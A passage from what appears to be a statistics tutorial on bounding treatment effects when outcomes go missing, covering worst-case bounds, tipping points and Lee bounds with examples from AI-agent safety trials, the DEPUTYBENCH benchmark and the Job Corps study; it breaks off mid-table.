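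In the ask-first trial, the harm rate lies between 12% and 32% in the intervention arm and between 18% and 28% in the control arm. The effect therefore lies between 12 − 28 = −16 and 32 − 18 = +14 percentage points. This range is 30 points wide because 20% of episodes are missing from the intervention arm and 10% from the control arm. Scoring the missing episodes the same way in both arms gave a fall of 6 points or a rise of 4, which covers only 10 of those 30 points.

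The data are compatible with every effect in the range, so an analyst can exclude part of it only by adding an assumption or collecting more outcomes.

Worst-case bounds give no useful answer for outcomes without limits. When developers in METR's trial abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, nobody could say how long those tasks might have taken, so the average time has no upper bound. An experimenter could replace the time with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the developer finished within eight hours. Scales with limits can still produce wide ranges. If a trial using a 100-point loneliness scale loses 10% of each arm, the possible average treatment effects span 20 points.

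Researchers can plan these calculations in advance. The protocol for *IL-1 Signal Inhibition In Alcoholic Hepatitis (ISAIAH)*, a drug trial, specifies a worst case in which every missing control patient improved and no missing treated patient did. It also specifies a best case and some intermediate ones. The expected dropout rate was 10%, which with arms of equal size implies a gap of 20 percentage points between the worst-case and best-case estimates of the treatment effect.

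### Sampling error

The range from −16 to +14 points treats the observed counts as exact. A second trial with the same design would produce slightly different counts, so both ends of the range have sampling error. The usual 95% margin is about 3.4 points at the lower end and 3.7 at the upper end. An interval that allows for both missing outcomes and sampling error therefore runs from about −19.4 to +17.7 points.

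With ten times as many episodes, the interval would still run from about −17.1 to +15.2.

### Bounds on the Active Site result

In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with and without language models differed most clearly in growing human cells. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, 21 had not succeeded at this task (11 in the language-model arm and 10 in the internet arm).

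Suppose the question is how many people would have succeeded if everyone had attended fully. The outcomes of these 21 are then missing, and the bounds follow from the counts that Hong and colleagues report:

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| No success, left or missed too many sessions | 11 | 10 |
| Success rate if none of them would have succeeded | 68.8% | 55.3% |
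| Success rate if all of them would have succeeded | 83.1% | 68.4% |

The difference lies between 68.8 − 68.4 = +0.4 points and 83.1 − 55.3 = +27.9 points (calculated from unrounded rates). Even under the least favourable assumption, the language-model arm is ahead, but by less than the 1.3 points that one person's result contributes.

Hong and colleagues measured a difference of 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to +28.1. The interval is close to the worst-case range only by coincidence, since it accounts for chance alone and the worst-case range accounts only for the 21 unknown outcomes. Allowing for both gives a range of roughly −14 to +42 points, so the trial cannot establish whether the models helped or hurt.

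None of the 25 people had succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The bounds for this outcome run from −17.2 to +15.5 points. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 21.6 points, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 15. The upper bound is just above that forecast, and reaching it would require all 13 of the 25 who were in the language-model arm to have succeeded. Of the 64 people who attended fully, only 4 succeeded.

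### Agents that asked and got no answer

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, faced a version of this problem that could easily arise in a trial of the ask-first instruction. Their benchmark gives agents office tasks in pairs. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400, and a notice lowers the supervisor's limit from 100,000 to 50,000. The agent should refuse the request if the lower limit is in effect and complete it if the limit has not yet changed.

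Agents could ask the user to verify something. In 174 of 6,768 runs of legitimate tasks, an agent asked a question for which the benchmark had no scripted reply. Zhao and Lin voided these runs and left them out of the main results, then repeated the analysis counting them as failures. Depending on the model, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, and the share of pairs in which the agent handled both requests correctly fell by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

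GPT 6 Luna, which had 67 void runs out of 564, had the largest drops. Its share of correctly handled pairs fell from 64.6% to 56.9%, and its lead over Seed 2.1 Turbo shrank from 8.3 points to 0.9.

Zhao and Lin report only the failure extreme. Their counts also give the other one, in which the agent would have completed every void task had someone answered:

| Legitimate tasks completed | GPT 6 Luna | GPT 6 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
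|---|---|---|---|
| Void runs, of 564 | 67 | 26 | 10 |
| Void runs left out | 76.7% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Void runs counted as failed | 67.6% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Void runs counted as completed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

GPT 6 Astra is slightly ahead of Grok 4.7 if the void runs are left out and 2 points behind if they count as failures. Scoring one model's void runs as failures and the other's as completions, and then the reverse, gives bounds of −3.7 and +2.7 points on the difference. The order of these two models therefore depends on what would have happened after an answer. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that rescoring cannot determine this.

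An ask-first instruction would make agents ask more questions, so a benchmark that provides no replies would lose more runs in the intervention arm. Counting those runs as failures would penalise the agents for following the instruction.

### Tipping points

Worst-case bounds allow the missing outcomes to take any possible values. A tipping-point analysis instead calculates how different the missing outcomes would have to be from the observed ones to change the conclusion, and leaves readers to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

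*Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes how two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, planned to test whether their conclusions depend on assumptions about missing outcomes. The analysts first fill in the missing outcomes, assuming they are missing at random. They then add penalties to the filled-in values until the conclusion changes.

In the ask-first trial, let p₁ be the harm rate among the 200 missing intervention episodes and p₀ the rate among the 100 missing control episodes. The two arms have equal harm rates when

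120 + 200p₁ = 180 + 100p₀, or p₁ = 30% + p₀ / 2

| Harm rate among missing control episodes | Harm rate among missing ask-first episodes that cancels the effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% |

The 40% tipping point was calculated earlier from the control arm's imputed outcomes. It rises to 60% if the missing episodes are equally dangerous in both arms.

The effect loses statistical significance before it vanishes. With p₀ at 20%, it is no longer significant at the 5% level once 50 of the 200 missing ask-first episodes (25%) are harmful. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives both thresholds for a simulated example with patient-reported scores. The treatment effect vanishes if missing treated patients score 7.2 points worse than predicted, but it loses significance at 4.7 points. Responders and non-responders already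 differed by 4 to 6 points on recorded characteristics, so a further hidden difference of 4.7 points is not implausible.

A similar benchmark for the ask-first trial is the harm rate among graded ask-first episodes with long tasks, which was 24%. If the missing episodes were harmful at that rate, 48 of the 200 episodes would be harmful. The instruction would still appear to reduce harm, but two more harmful episodes would make the result non-significant. A 40% harm rate among the missing episodes is hard to believe if the agents were mostly waiting for permission, but may be plausible if destructive commands crashed the sandboxes.

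Smoking cessation trials face the same choice, and analysts often count everyone they cannot reach as still smoking. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, treat this rule as one of a wider set of assumptions. In two trials, with 489 and 1,758 participants, they found that the size and significance of the effect changed considerably only under quite extreme assumptions.

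### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Cochran gave up on worst-case bounds because they were often too conservative, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls them often uninteresting in practice because they tend to include zero. The book makes this criticism about bounds in studies without random assignment, where each unit is missing one of its two potential outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, those bounds are always 100 percentage points apart and always include zero. In a randomised trial that loses 5% of each arm, the bounds are only 10 points apart and can exclude zero if the effect is large.

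Even so, small losses can obscure modest effects. In simulations, *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) found that bounds quickly became very wide with less than 5% of the data missing. If an instruction really cut harm from 20% to 15% and both arms lost the same share of episodes at random, the bounds would exclude zero only if that share were below about 4.8%.

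*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome by about 17 points and about 21% of outcomes are missing. The worst-case bounds run from −7 to +35 points, so the treatment could either lower or raise the risk. Rubinstein and colleagues call such bounds "overly wide" and narrow them with further assumptions. An analyst might make assumptions about what share of the losses could be related to the outcome, or about whether missing units do worse than observed ones.

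Both kinds of assumption are available in the ask-first trial:

| Assumption | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −16 to +14 |
| The 40 setup failures in each arm struck at random | −12.5 to +10.4 |
| Missing episodes are at least as harmful, on average, as graded ones in the same arm | −13 to +12 |
| Both | −10 to +9.2 |

The first assumption is easy to defend, because the agent had not yet started when the setup failed. The second is plausible if long, risky tasks are more likely to go missing. The table shows that even under both assumptions, the instruction could either reduce or increase harm. An analyst who reports a fall of 5 points is therefore relying on a stronger assumption.

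The extremes are rarely believable, as critics point out. Nobody would expect all 200 missing ask-first episodes to be harmful and none of the 100 missing control episodes to be. But the width of the bounds measures how much the data leave unknown, so it is not a defect of the method. A narrower interval from the same data depends on an added assumption, which readers need to know. The bounds are more useful as a starting point than as a final answer, and a tipping-point analysis can then show how strong an assumption the conclusion needs.

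Recovering outcomes narrows the range without such assumptions. DiNardo and colleagues call complete data collection the best strategy, though rarely a feasible one. Following up a random sample of the missing episodes can achieve much of the same benefit. If the ask-first trial follows up 50 missing episodes per arm and fails to recover 6 in the ask-first arm and 12 in the control arm, the width falls from 30 points to 20 × 6/50 + 10 × 12/50, or 4.8 points. Sampling error increases because each recovered episode represents several others, but a larger follow-up sample can reduce this error.

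## Lee bounds

Lee bounds are usually much narrower than worst-case bounds, because they add an assumption about which outcomes go missing and cover only the always-observed group (units that would be gradeable in either arm). Lee developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008) to find out whether a job training programme raised wages, even though only people with jobs have wages.

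### The two assumptions

Lee bounds assume random assignment and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that assignment to the intervention change gradeability in only one direction. In the ask-first trial, where the intervention arm lost more outcomes, this means R(1) ≤ R(0) for every episode. Under this assumption, the instruction may cause an episode to time out that would otherwise have finished, but it never makes an episode gradeable that would otherwise have been lost. This rules out one of the four response types, episodes observed only under the intervention.

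The causes of the losses make monotonicity fairly plausible. Setup failures happen before the agent reads the instruction, so they would have happened in either arm. All the extra losses in the ask-first arm are timeouts, as expected if agents spend time waiting for an answer. Monotonicity would fail if the instruction also prevented some losses, for example by stopping agents from crashing their own sandboxes.

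Lee notes that experimenters cannot test monotonicity using only data on arms, outcomes and missingness. They don't have to know the direction in advance, though. They need only assume that it is the same for every unit, and then trim whichever arm has more observed outcomes.

### The trimming argument

Let r₁ and r₀ be the gradeable shares in the intervention and control arms, here 0.8 and 0.9. Under monotonicity, any episode gradeable with the instruction would also have been gradeable without it. All 800 graded ask-first episodes are therefore always-observed, and their 15% harm rate needs no adjustment.

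The control arm's 900 graded episodes are a mixture. Random assignment puts about as many always-observed episodes in this arm as in the other, so about 800 of the 900 are always observed. The other 100 are extras, which would have been lost if the agent had received the instruction. Their share of the graded control episodes is

p = (r₀ − r₁) / r₀ = (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.9 = 11.1%

and the average of the graded control episodes is

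(1 − p) × average of the always observed + p × average of the extras

The experimenter knows how many extras there are but not which episodes they are, so the bounds come from the two extreme cases. If all 100 are harmful, removing them leaves 80 harmful episodes among 800, a harm rate of 10%. If all 100 are harmless, removing them leaves 180 harmful episodes among 800, a rate of 22.5%. The effect in the always-observed group therefore lies between 15 − 22.5 = −7.5 and 15 − 10 = +5 percentage points.

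For a continuous outcome, the analyst sorts the graded control outcomes and removes a share p from the bottom or the top:

smallest effect = E[Y | D = 1, R = 1] − E[Y | D = 0, R = 1, Y ≥ y(p)]

largest effect = E[Y | D = 1, R = 1] − E[Y | D = 0, R = 1, Y ≤ y(1 − p)]

Here a share p of the graded control outcomes lies below y(p), and a share p lies above y(1 − p). The always-observed units make up a share 1 − p of the graded control units, so their average outcome can be no higher than the average of the top 1 − p of the outcomes and no lower than the average of the bottom 1 − p. If the intervention arm has more observed outcomes, the analyst trims that arm instead.

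Unlike worst-case bounds, this method works for outcomes without upper or lower limits, because trimming uses only values that somebody observed.

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate A in the arm that has more observed outcomes, the rate in that arm's always-observed group lies between

(A − p) / (1 − p)  and  A / (1 − p)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, give a modern account of the method, and in the supplement Samii and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. With A at 20% and p at 11.1%, it gives the same 10% and 22.5%.

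When an arm has too few units with the outcome to be trimmed, the analyst needs a rule for choosing which other units to remove. *Lee Bounds in Practice*, by the World Bank economist David McKenzie on Development Impact, gives an example from his study of a business plan competition, where the outcome was whether a firm was still open. He had to trim 33 firms from the treatment group. For the upper bound he needed to remove closed firms, but there were only 11, so he removed those and 22 randomly chosen open firms, which left a survival rate of 100%. The choice among firms with the same outcome doesn't affect a simple survival rate, but it can affect a regression that includes other variables.

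In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, completion rates were 85.9% in the fourteen-day arm and 74.3% in the control arm, so p is about 14%. If scores on a continuous outcome such as loneliness follow a bell curve, removing that share from one end shifts the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The Lee bounds would extend that far on either side of the complete-case estimate, so the estimated effect would keep the same sign across the bounds only if it were larger than that.

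### Why no tighter bounds follow

Lee proves that these bounds are "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or another assumption. In the ask-first trial, the 100 extras could include any number h of harmful episodes from 0 to 100, leaving the always-observed control episodes with a harm rate of (180 − h) / 800. Every value of h fits the observed 180 harmful episodes among 900 graded ones, so the data cannot rule out any of the corresponding effects.

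For continuous outcomes, Lee takes any effect within the bounds and constructs two distributions, one for the always-observed units and one for the extras. Mixing these in the right proportions reproduces the observed distribution exactly. The data also determine the share of extras, so they cannot narrow the range further.

The proof allows a comparison between Lee's method and others that use the same assumptions. Alan Krueger and Diane Whitmore studied a Tennessee experiment in which small classes encouraged more pupils to take a college entrance exam. One of their upper bounds on the effect of small classes was equivalent to giving the extra exam-takers a score of zero. Lee's method gives these pupils the lowest scores that pupils actually got, so its upper bound is never larger.

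### Different ranges for different groups

Now suppose the ask-first arm had lost fewer outcomes and done less harm, with 880 graded episodes, of which 88 were harmful. The control arm is unchanged.

| | Original trial | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Graded ask-first episodes | 800 | 880 |
| Harmful among them | 120 (15%) | 88 (10%) |
| Control episodes to trim | 100 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Control harm rate after trimming | 10% to 22.5% | 18.2% to 20.5% |
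| Lee bounds (points) | −7.5 to +5 | −10.5 to −8.2 |
| Worst-case bounds (points) | −16 to +14 | −19.2 to +2.8 |

In the variant, the Lee bounds show a clear reduction in harm, while the worst-case bounds still allow an increase. Both ranges are correct, because the Lee bounds cover only the 88% of episodes that are always observed and the worst-case bounds cover all episodes.

Of every 1,000 episodes in the variant, 880 are always observed, 20 are gradeable only without the instruction, and 100 are never gradeable. The instruction prevents a net 72 to 92 harmful episodes among the 880. The 100 that are never gradeable provide no information in either arm, so the instruction could have made all of them harmful or prevented harm in all of them, which would change the overall effect by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

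Lee bounds are narrower than worst-case bounds only because they apply to a smaller group. Monotonicity restricts which outcomes go missing but not what their values are, so it does not narrow the worst-case range. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*, likewise point out that Lee's approach does not recover the average effect for the entire study population.

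For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the worst-case range is the sum of the two arms' missing rates. The width of the Lee bounds is the difference between those rates divided by the always-observed share, unless the trimmed rate reaches 0% or 100%. In the variant, the missing rates add up to 22 points, so the worst-case range is 22 points wide. They differ by 2 points, and dividing that by the always-observed share of 0.88 gives Lee bounds 2.3 points wide.

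Lee bounds can therefore be narrow even when most participants are lost. McKenzie gives the example of a survey with response rates of 32% in the treatment group and 31% in the control group. The bounds would be narrow, but they would apply to fewer than a third of the participants. He recommends also checking whether the people who were lost resemble those who stayed.

Which range to use depends on the decision. A company that plans to put the instruction in every prompt needs to know the effect on all episodes, including long ones that tend to time out. But if the outcome is undefined for some units, an effect exists only in the always-observed group. In the earlier example of a medical chatbot told to decline when unsure, trimming 200 of the control arm's 1,000 answers puts that arm's accuracy between 62.5% and 87.5%, compared with 80% for the instructed chatbot. The effect on the questions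 both would answer therefore lies between −7.5 and +17.5 points, a range that includes the true effect of zero.

### The Job Corps trial

Lee's own application also had undefined outcomes. He used a trial of Job Corps, a US programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about 1,100 hours of teaching and vocational training, usually while they live at one of its centres. The trial, which the Department of Labor funded in the mid-1990s, randomly assigned applicants either to have access to the programme or to be barred from it for three years. Lee analysed 9,145 people whose employment records were complete for all 208 weeks of follow-up, so his bounds deal with wages missing through unemployment, not survey dropout.

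The programme affected who had a job. Participants were less likely than the control group to be working during the early part of the follow-up, while many were still in training, and more likely later on. Lee trimmed whichever group had more people in work:

| Week | Employed, control | Employed, programme | Share trimmed | Effect on hourly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42.2% | 34.2% | 18.9% of control | −7.4% to +12.7% |
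| 90 | 46.00% | 46.01% | 0.03% of programme | +4.2% to +4.3% |
| 135 | 51.7% | 54.5% | 5.1% of programme | −1.6% to +7.6% |
| 180 | 54.0% | 58.3% | 7.2% of programme | −3.3% to +8.7% |
| 208 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 6.8% of programme | −1.9% to +9.3% |

Lee measured wages on a logarithmic scale, where small differences are approximately percentages. At week 208, the average log wage was 1.997 in the control group and 2.031 in the programme group, a difference of 3.4%. Removing the lowest 6.8% of programme wages raised that group's average to 2.090, and removing the highest 6.8% lowered it to 1.978. Subtracting the control average from each gives bounds of −1.9% and +9.3%. The worst-case bounds at week 208 ran from about −75% to +80%, which is 14 times as wide.

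At week 90, wages were missing for 54% of people, but the bounds almost meet because employment rates were nearly identical in the two groups. Under monotonicity, equal rates mean that the workers in both groups would have been employed under either assignment, so their wages can be compared directly. Lee found that the workers in the two groups had similar baseline characteristics (p = 0.85), which is consistent with monotonicity. However, this check would miss a violation if the people who gained jobs and those who lost them had similar backgrounds. Samii and colleagues later concluded that the programme had raised employment for some people and lowered it for others.

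The week-208 bounds include zero, but Lee argues that they still support the view that the training raised skills. Participants spent time in training that they could have spent working. He estimates that if the training had taught them nothing useful, the lost work experience would have lowered their wages by about 5.8%, which is well outside the bounds.

### Judging which end is more plausible

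The two ends of Lee's range rest on opposite assumptions about the people who had jobs only because of the programme. The lower bound for Job Corps requires that these people were the programme's highest earners. Lee considers this unlikely because people on the margin of employment tend to earn the least, so he gives more weight to the upper bound.

McKenzie makes a similar argument about bounds that change the sign of a result. A colleague had found that a welfare programme reduced homelessness, but one of the Lee bounds indicated an increase. The effect would equal that bound only if all the extra participants lost from the control group had housing. McKenzie points out that this would be hard to believe if few people in the control group had housing and people with housing were easier to find.

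In the ask-first trial, the extras are control episodes that would have timed out if the agent had stopped to ask. They probably come mostly from long tasks, and 30% of the graded control episodes on long tasks were harmful. If 30% of the extras were also harmful, removing them would leave 150 harmful episodes among 800, and the effect would be a fall of 3.8 points. If we assume only that the extras were at least as harmful as the average graded control episode, the effect lies between −5 and +5 points. The complete-case estimate, a fall of 5 points, would then be the most favourable possible result for the always-observed group.

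### Confidence intervals

A repeat of the trial would give slightly different bounds. Lee identifies three sources of sampling error in the trimmed average: the spread of the remaining outcomes, the cut-off value and the share to trim. In Job Corps, uncertainty about the share to trim contributed the most at week 208. An analyst who treats that share as known will therefore usually overstate the precision of the bounds.

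A 95% confidence interval for a bounded effect can be built to cover either the whole range between the true bounds or only the true effect. The first kind runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower bound to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper bound. The second, due to Guido Imbens and Charles Manski, can be shorter because the effect cannot be at both ends of the range at once. It multiplies the standard errors by about 1.645 when the range is wide compared with them, and the multiplier rises to 1.96 as the range shrinks to a point.

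| | Original trial | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Lee bounds (points) | −7.5 to +5 | −10.5 to −8.2 |
| Standard errors of the two bounds | 2.0 and 2.6 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| Multiplier | 1.645 | 1.68 |
| 95% interval for the effect | −10.8 to +9.3 | −13.3 to −4.6 |

The variant still shows a reduction in harm for the always-observed group after allowing for chance.

However, the variant is close to a case where the usual formulas are unreliable. The arms' attrition rates differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true difference could be zero or have the opposite sign, and the analyst might have trimmed the wrong arm. Lee advises also reporting the untrimmed estimate, and suggests the union of the trimmed and untrimmed intervals as a cautious option. In the variant, the untrimmed interval runs from −13.3 to −6.7 points and lies inside the trimmed interval, so the union is the same as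 the trimmed interval.

Trimming is still necessary even though the attrition difference in the variant is not statistically significant. McKenzie explains that the size of the difference determines the bounds, and that even an insignificant difference of 3 points could change a result if the extra units all had extreme outcomes.

### Repeated episodes of the same task

The intervals above treat all 2,000 episodes as independent. An experimenter with a limited number of tasks may run each one many times, and episodes of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. They also tend to go missing together, since a task that takes too long once will probably do so again.

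Suppose the experimenter in the variant assigned whole tasks to arms, with 100 tasks in each arm and 10 episodes per task. If a fifth of the variation in results lies between tasks, the standard errors grow by a factor of about √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67. The 95% interval for the effect then widens to between −15.5 and −2.0 points, which narrowly excludes zero.

If every task runs in both arms, differences in how dangerous the tasks are largely cancel out. The instruction's effect may still vary between tasks, and the standard error should reflect that variation if the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about other tasks.

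A bootstrap can handle both designs. It estimates sampling error by repeating the analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the episodes of each task together. If whole tasks were assigned to arms, draw separately within each arm.
2. Recalculate both attrition rates and the share to trim.
3. Trim again and record both bounds.
4. Repeat these steps many times and use the spread of each bound as its standard error.

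The second step is easy to forget, but skipping it means treating the share to trim as known. Standard software may not do all this automatically. McKenzie notes that the usual Stata command does not handle clustered trials, so he programs the trimming himself.

### Tightening the bounds with baseline data

Data recorded before assignment can narrow Lee bounds. The analyst uses these data to divide the units into groups, calculates bounds within each group and averages them, weighting each group by its share of the always-observed units. *Lee's treatment effect bounds for non-random sample selection* (Tauchmann, 2013) estimates these shares from the graded units in the arm with more attrition.

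Lee uses an extreme case to show how a baseline variable can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the workers earn a high wage and half a low one, and a baseline variable perfectly predicts which. Without that variable, the analyst trims only low earners for one bound and only high earners for the other. With it, the analyst trims within each wage group, where everyone earns the same, so neither group's average changes. If the analyst trims the same share from both groups, the overall average does not change either, and the two bounds are equal.

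Real variables predict less well. Lee divided the Job Corps sample into five groups by the wage that people's baseline characteristics predicted. This narrowed the bounds at week 208 by about 11%, to between −1.2% and +8.9%. In Tauchmann's illustration, which uses data on 48 patients in a drug trial, grouping by age narrowed the bounds on extra survival time more, from 2.9–14.3 months to 7.0–12.6 months.

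With yes-or-no outcomes, a baseline variable can fail to narrow the bounds even if it predicts both harm and attrition. In the ask-first trial, each arm has 450 graded short episodes, so the analyst trims nothing and the effect on short tasks is −2 points. For long tasks, the analyst trims 100 of the 450 graded control episodes, and the effect lies between −14.6 and +14 points. Weighting these results by the 450 short and 350 long always-observed episodes gives −7.5 to +5 points, the same bounds as without splitting by task length.

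Grouping did not help because the long control tasks included 135 harmful and 315 harmless episodes, so the 100 extras could all have been harmful or all harmless. A variable narrows the range if it puts the extras in a group with too few harmful or too few harmless episodes to account for all of them. For example, suppose all 100 extras came from document-drafting tasks, and only 20 of the 300 graded control episodes with those tasks were harmful. At most 20 extras could then be harmful, and the control harm rate after trimming would be between 20% and 22.5%. With the same 1,700 graded episodes, the effect would now lie between −7.5 and −5 points, which is a reduction in harm before allowing for chance.

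The basic method works only with a few groups. Tauchmann warns that if the groups are too small, attrition will by chance be higher in the intervention arm in some groups and in the control arm in others, and the estimate may fail. The analyst must also convert a continuous variable, such as expected running time, into categories. Samii and colleagues use machine learning to avoid both restrictions. For an agent trial, the most useful single variable may be each task's harm rate in pilot runs without the intervention, divided into three or four levels before the trial begins.

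## When the intervention both loses and saves outcomes

Lee bounds assume an intervention changes gradeability in only one direction, but many interventions could plausibly change it in both. A prompt telling an agent to be careful may make it refuse some requests it would otherwise have carried out. It may also make the agent abandon a failing approach it would otherwise have repeated until time ran out.

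Suppose a trial of such a caution prompt measures whether finished work contains a harmful error. This outcome is undefined if the agent refuses or never finishes. The totals are the same as in the ask-first trial:

| | Control arm | Caution-prompt arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Endless loops | 80 | 30 |
| Refusals | 20 | 170 |
| Gradeable | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful, among gradeable | 180 | 120 |

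The prompt arm has 100 fewer gradeable episodes, but this net figure may combine 150 lost to extra refusals with 50 saved from loops.

People can also react to the same intervention in opposite ways. An AI assistant may keep some participants who would otherwise have left out of boredom and annoy others into leaving. Samii and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that invited 986 people to talk online with a supporter of another political party. Only the treatment group knew their partner supported another party, and 45.2% of them finished, compared with 39.5% of the control group. The reanalysis found evidence that this information kept some people and drove others away, perhaps because some find a political opponent more interesting than a random stranger and others would rather not talk to one.

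Lee bounds can be wrong when an intervention saves many outcomes and loses only a few, or the reverse. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, gives an example in which a treatment has no effect on the always-observed group. In it, 47.5% of units are always observed, 30% are observed only with the treatment and 2.5% only without it. Lee's method treats the whole 50% observed in the control arm as always observed, so it trims 35% of the treated outcomes when it should trim 39%. The resulting bounds, 0.02 to 1.46, exclude the true effect of zero.

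### Testing for both directions

If an intervention can only reduce gradeability, the completion rate cannot rise on any task, apart from chance. An experimenter can check this by running each task many times in both arms. Suppose two tasks in the caution-prompt trial give these results:

| Task | Gradeable without the prompt | Gradeable with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a script that keeps failing its test | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
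| Change a supplier's bank details | 48 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

Chance would produce either difference less than once in 1,000 trials, so the prompt does not work in one direction for all episodes.

With many tasks, a few will seem to go the wrong way by chance, so the test has to allow for that. For 100 tasks with 50 runs per arm, a simple correction requires a rise of roughly 33 percentage points on a task that finishes about half the time. Grouping similar tasks in advance makes smaller reversals detectable. With 500 episodes per arm, a rise from 84% to 94% would be clear.

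Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, applied this kind of test to the Job Corps trial, grouping applicants by what they reported at the start. Between weeks 60 and 89, the programme lowered employment on average but raised it among applicants who had recently received welfare benefits. Between weeks 153 and 186, it raised employment on average but lowered it among applicants arrested in the year before applying. Semenova concluded in 2021 that monotonicity fails in Job Corps, but by 2025 had softened this to "unlikely to hold".

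This undermines Lee's most precise result, the nearly identical bounds at week 90, which relied on monotonicity and almost equal employment rates. The rates would also have been equal if the programme had helped some people into work and kept as many others out, but then the two groups would have had different kinds of people in work.

The test can refute monotonicity but not confirm it, because even when a task's completion rate rises from 40% to 80%, the prompt may still cause the agent to refuse some episodes.

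### Bounds without monotonicity

Without monotonicity, both arms can contain graded episodes that the other arm would have lost, so the analyst has to trim both. Let a be the always-observed share of all episodes, and let r₁ and r₀ be the gradeable shares in the intervention and control arms. The shares to trim are

1 − a / r₁ in the intervention arm and 1 − a / r₀ in the control arm

Lee and Liu (2025), in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection*, give bounds of this form for any known value of a. (Ying-Ying Lee is not the Lee of Lee bounds.)

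We can't calculate a from the data, but we can bound it. It is at most the smaller of the two arms' gradeable shares, which is 80% in the ask-first trial. It is at least r₁ + r₀ − 1, which is 70% here, because losses of 20% in one arm and 10% in the other can affect at most 30% of episodes, even if they never overlap.

Suppose 5% of episodes are gradeable only with the instruction. Then a is 75%, so 750 of the 800 graded ask-first episodes are always observed. The number of harmful episodes among those 750 is 70 (9.3%) if the other 50 are all harmful, and 120 (16%) if they are all harmless. In the control arm, the analyst removes 150 of the 900 graded episodes, so between 30 and 180 of the remaining 750 are harmful (4% to 24%). The effect lies between 9.3 − 24 = −14.7 and 16 − 4 = +12 percentage points.

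The share gradeable only under the intervention serves as a sensitivity parameter, a number that the analyst varies to see how the result changes:

| Gradeable only with the instruction | Always observed | Effect in the always-observed group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (monotonicity) | 80% | −7.5 to +5 |
| 1% | 79% | −8.9 to +6.3 |
| 5% | 75% | −14.7 to +12 |
| 8% | 72% | −19.4 to +16.7 |
| 10% (the maximum) | 70% | −22.9 to +17.1 |

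The bounds widen quickly because each saved episode means trimming one more episode from each arm, while the group shrinks. At about 6% and above, they are wider than the worst-case bounds for all episodes, which run from −16 to +14 points.

The recorded reasons for missing outcomes can help limit the share of episodes that are gradeable only with the intervention. In the ask-first trial, 30 control episodes timed out. If the instruction can save only those episodes, and other failures would affect the same episodes in either arm, this share is at most 3% and the effect lies between −11.7 and +9.1 points.

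An analyst can also calculate how large a violation of monotonicity a conclusion would survive. In the variant of the trial with 880 graded ask-first episodes, the Lee bounds put the reduction in harm at 8.2 to 10.5 points. For that reduction to disappear, at least 7.2% of episodes would have to be gradeable only with the instruction, or about 4% after allowing for chance.

Okamoto's own method also uses a sensitivity parameter, but it narrows the range by adding an assumption. In the ask-first trial, the assumption is that the episodes the instruction saves have the same average potential outcomes as the other graded episodes in the ask-first arm. The harm rate in that arm then needs no trimming and stays at 15%, and with 5% saved the effect lies between −9 and +11 points. The assumption is plausible if random faults determine which episodes the instruction saves. It is less plausible if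 the instruction gets agents out of loops on difficult tasks, where mistakes may be more common.

### Letting the direction vary by cause or task

A log that records why each episode ended can replace guesswork about a. Viviens (2026), in *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings*, allows each cause of loss to have its own direction. For the caution prompt, this means that it may prevent loops but never cause them, and may cause refusals but never prevent them. An episode is then always observed unless the agent would loop without the prompt or refuse with it:

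a = 1 − share of loops in the control arm − share of refusals in the prompt arm = 1 − 0.08 − 0.17 = 75%

Viviens also has to assume that no episode would loop without the prompt and end in refusal with it. Some probably would, since an agent told to be careful might decline a task it would otherwise have got stuck on. The formula subtracts such episodes twice, so the true share would be above 75%. The bounds calculated at 75%, from −14.7 to +12 points, would then be wider than necessary but still valid.

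Viviens applied the method to a Colombian job training programme, assuming that training made people more likely to answer the follow-up survey but less likely to hold a salaried job. Among people with recorded salaries, training appeared to raise earnings by about 12%. For the always-observed group, the bounds on the effect ran from −0.10 to +0.32 on a logarithmic scale, so the effect could have been zero.

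Semenova's solution is conditional monotonicity. The direction may differ between groups defined by baseline data, but it must be the same for everyone within a group. Suppose half the tasks in the caution-prompt trial are repairs, where all the loops occur, and half are account changes, where all the refusals occur:

| | Repairs, control | Repairs, prompt | Account changes, control | Account changes, prompt |
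|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
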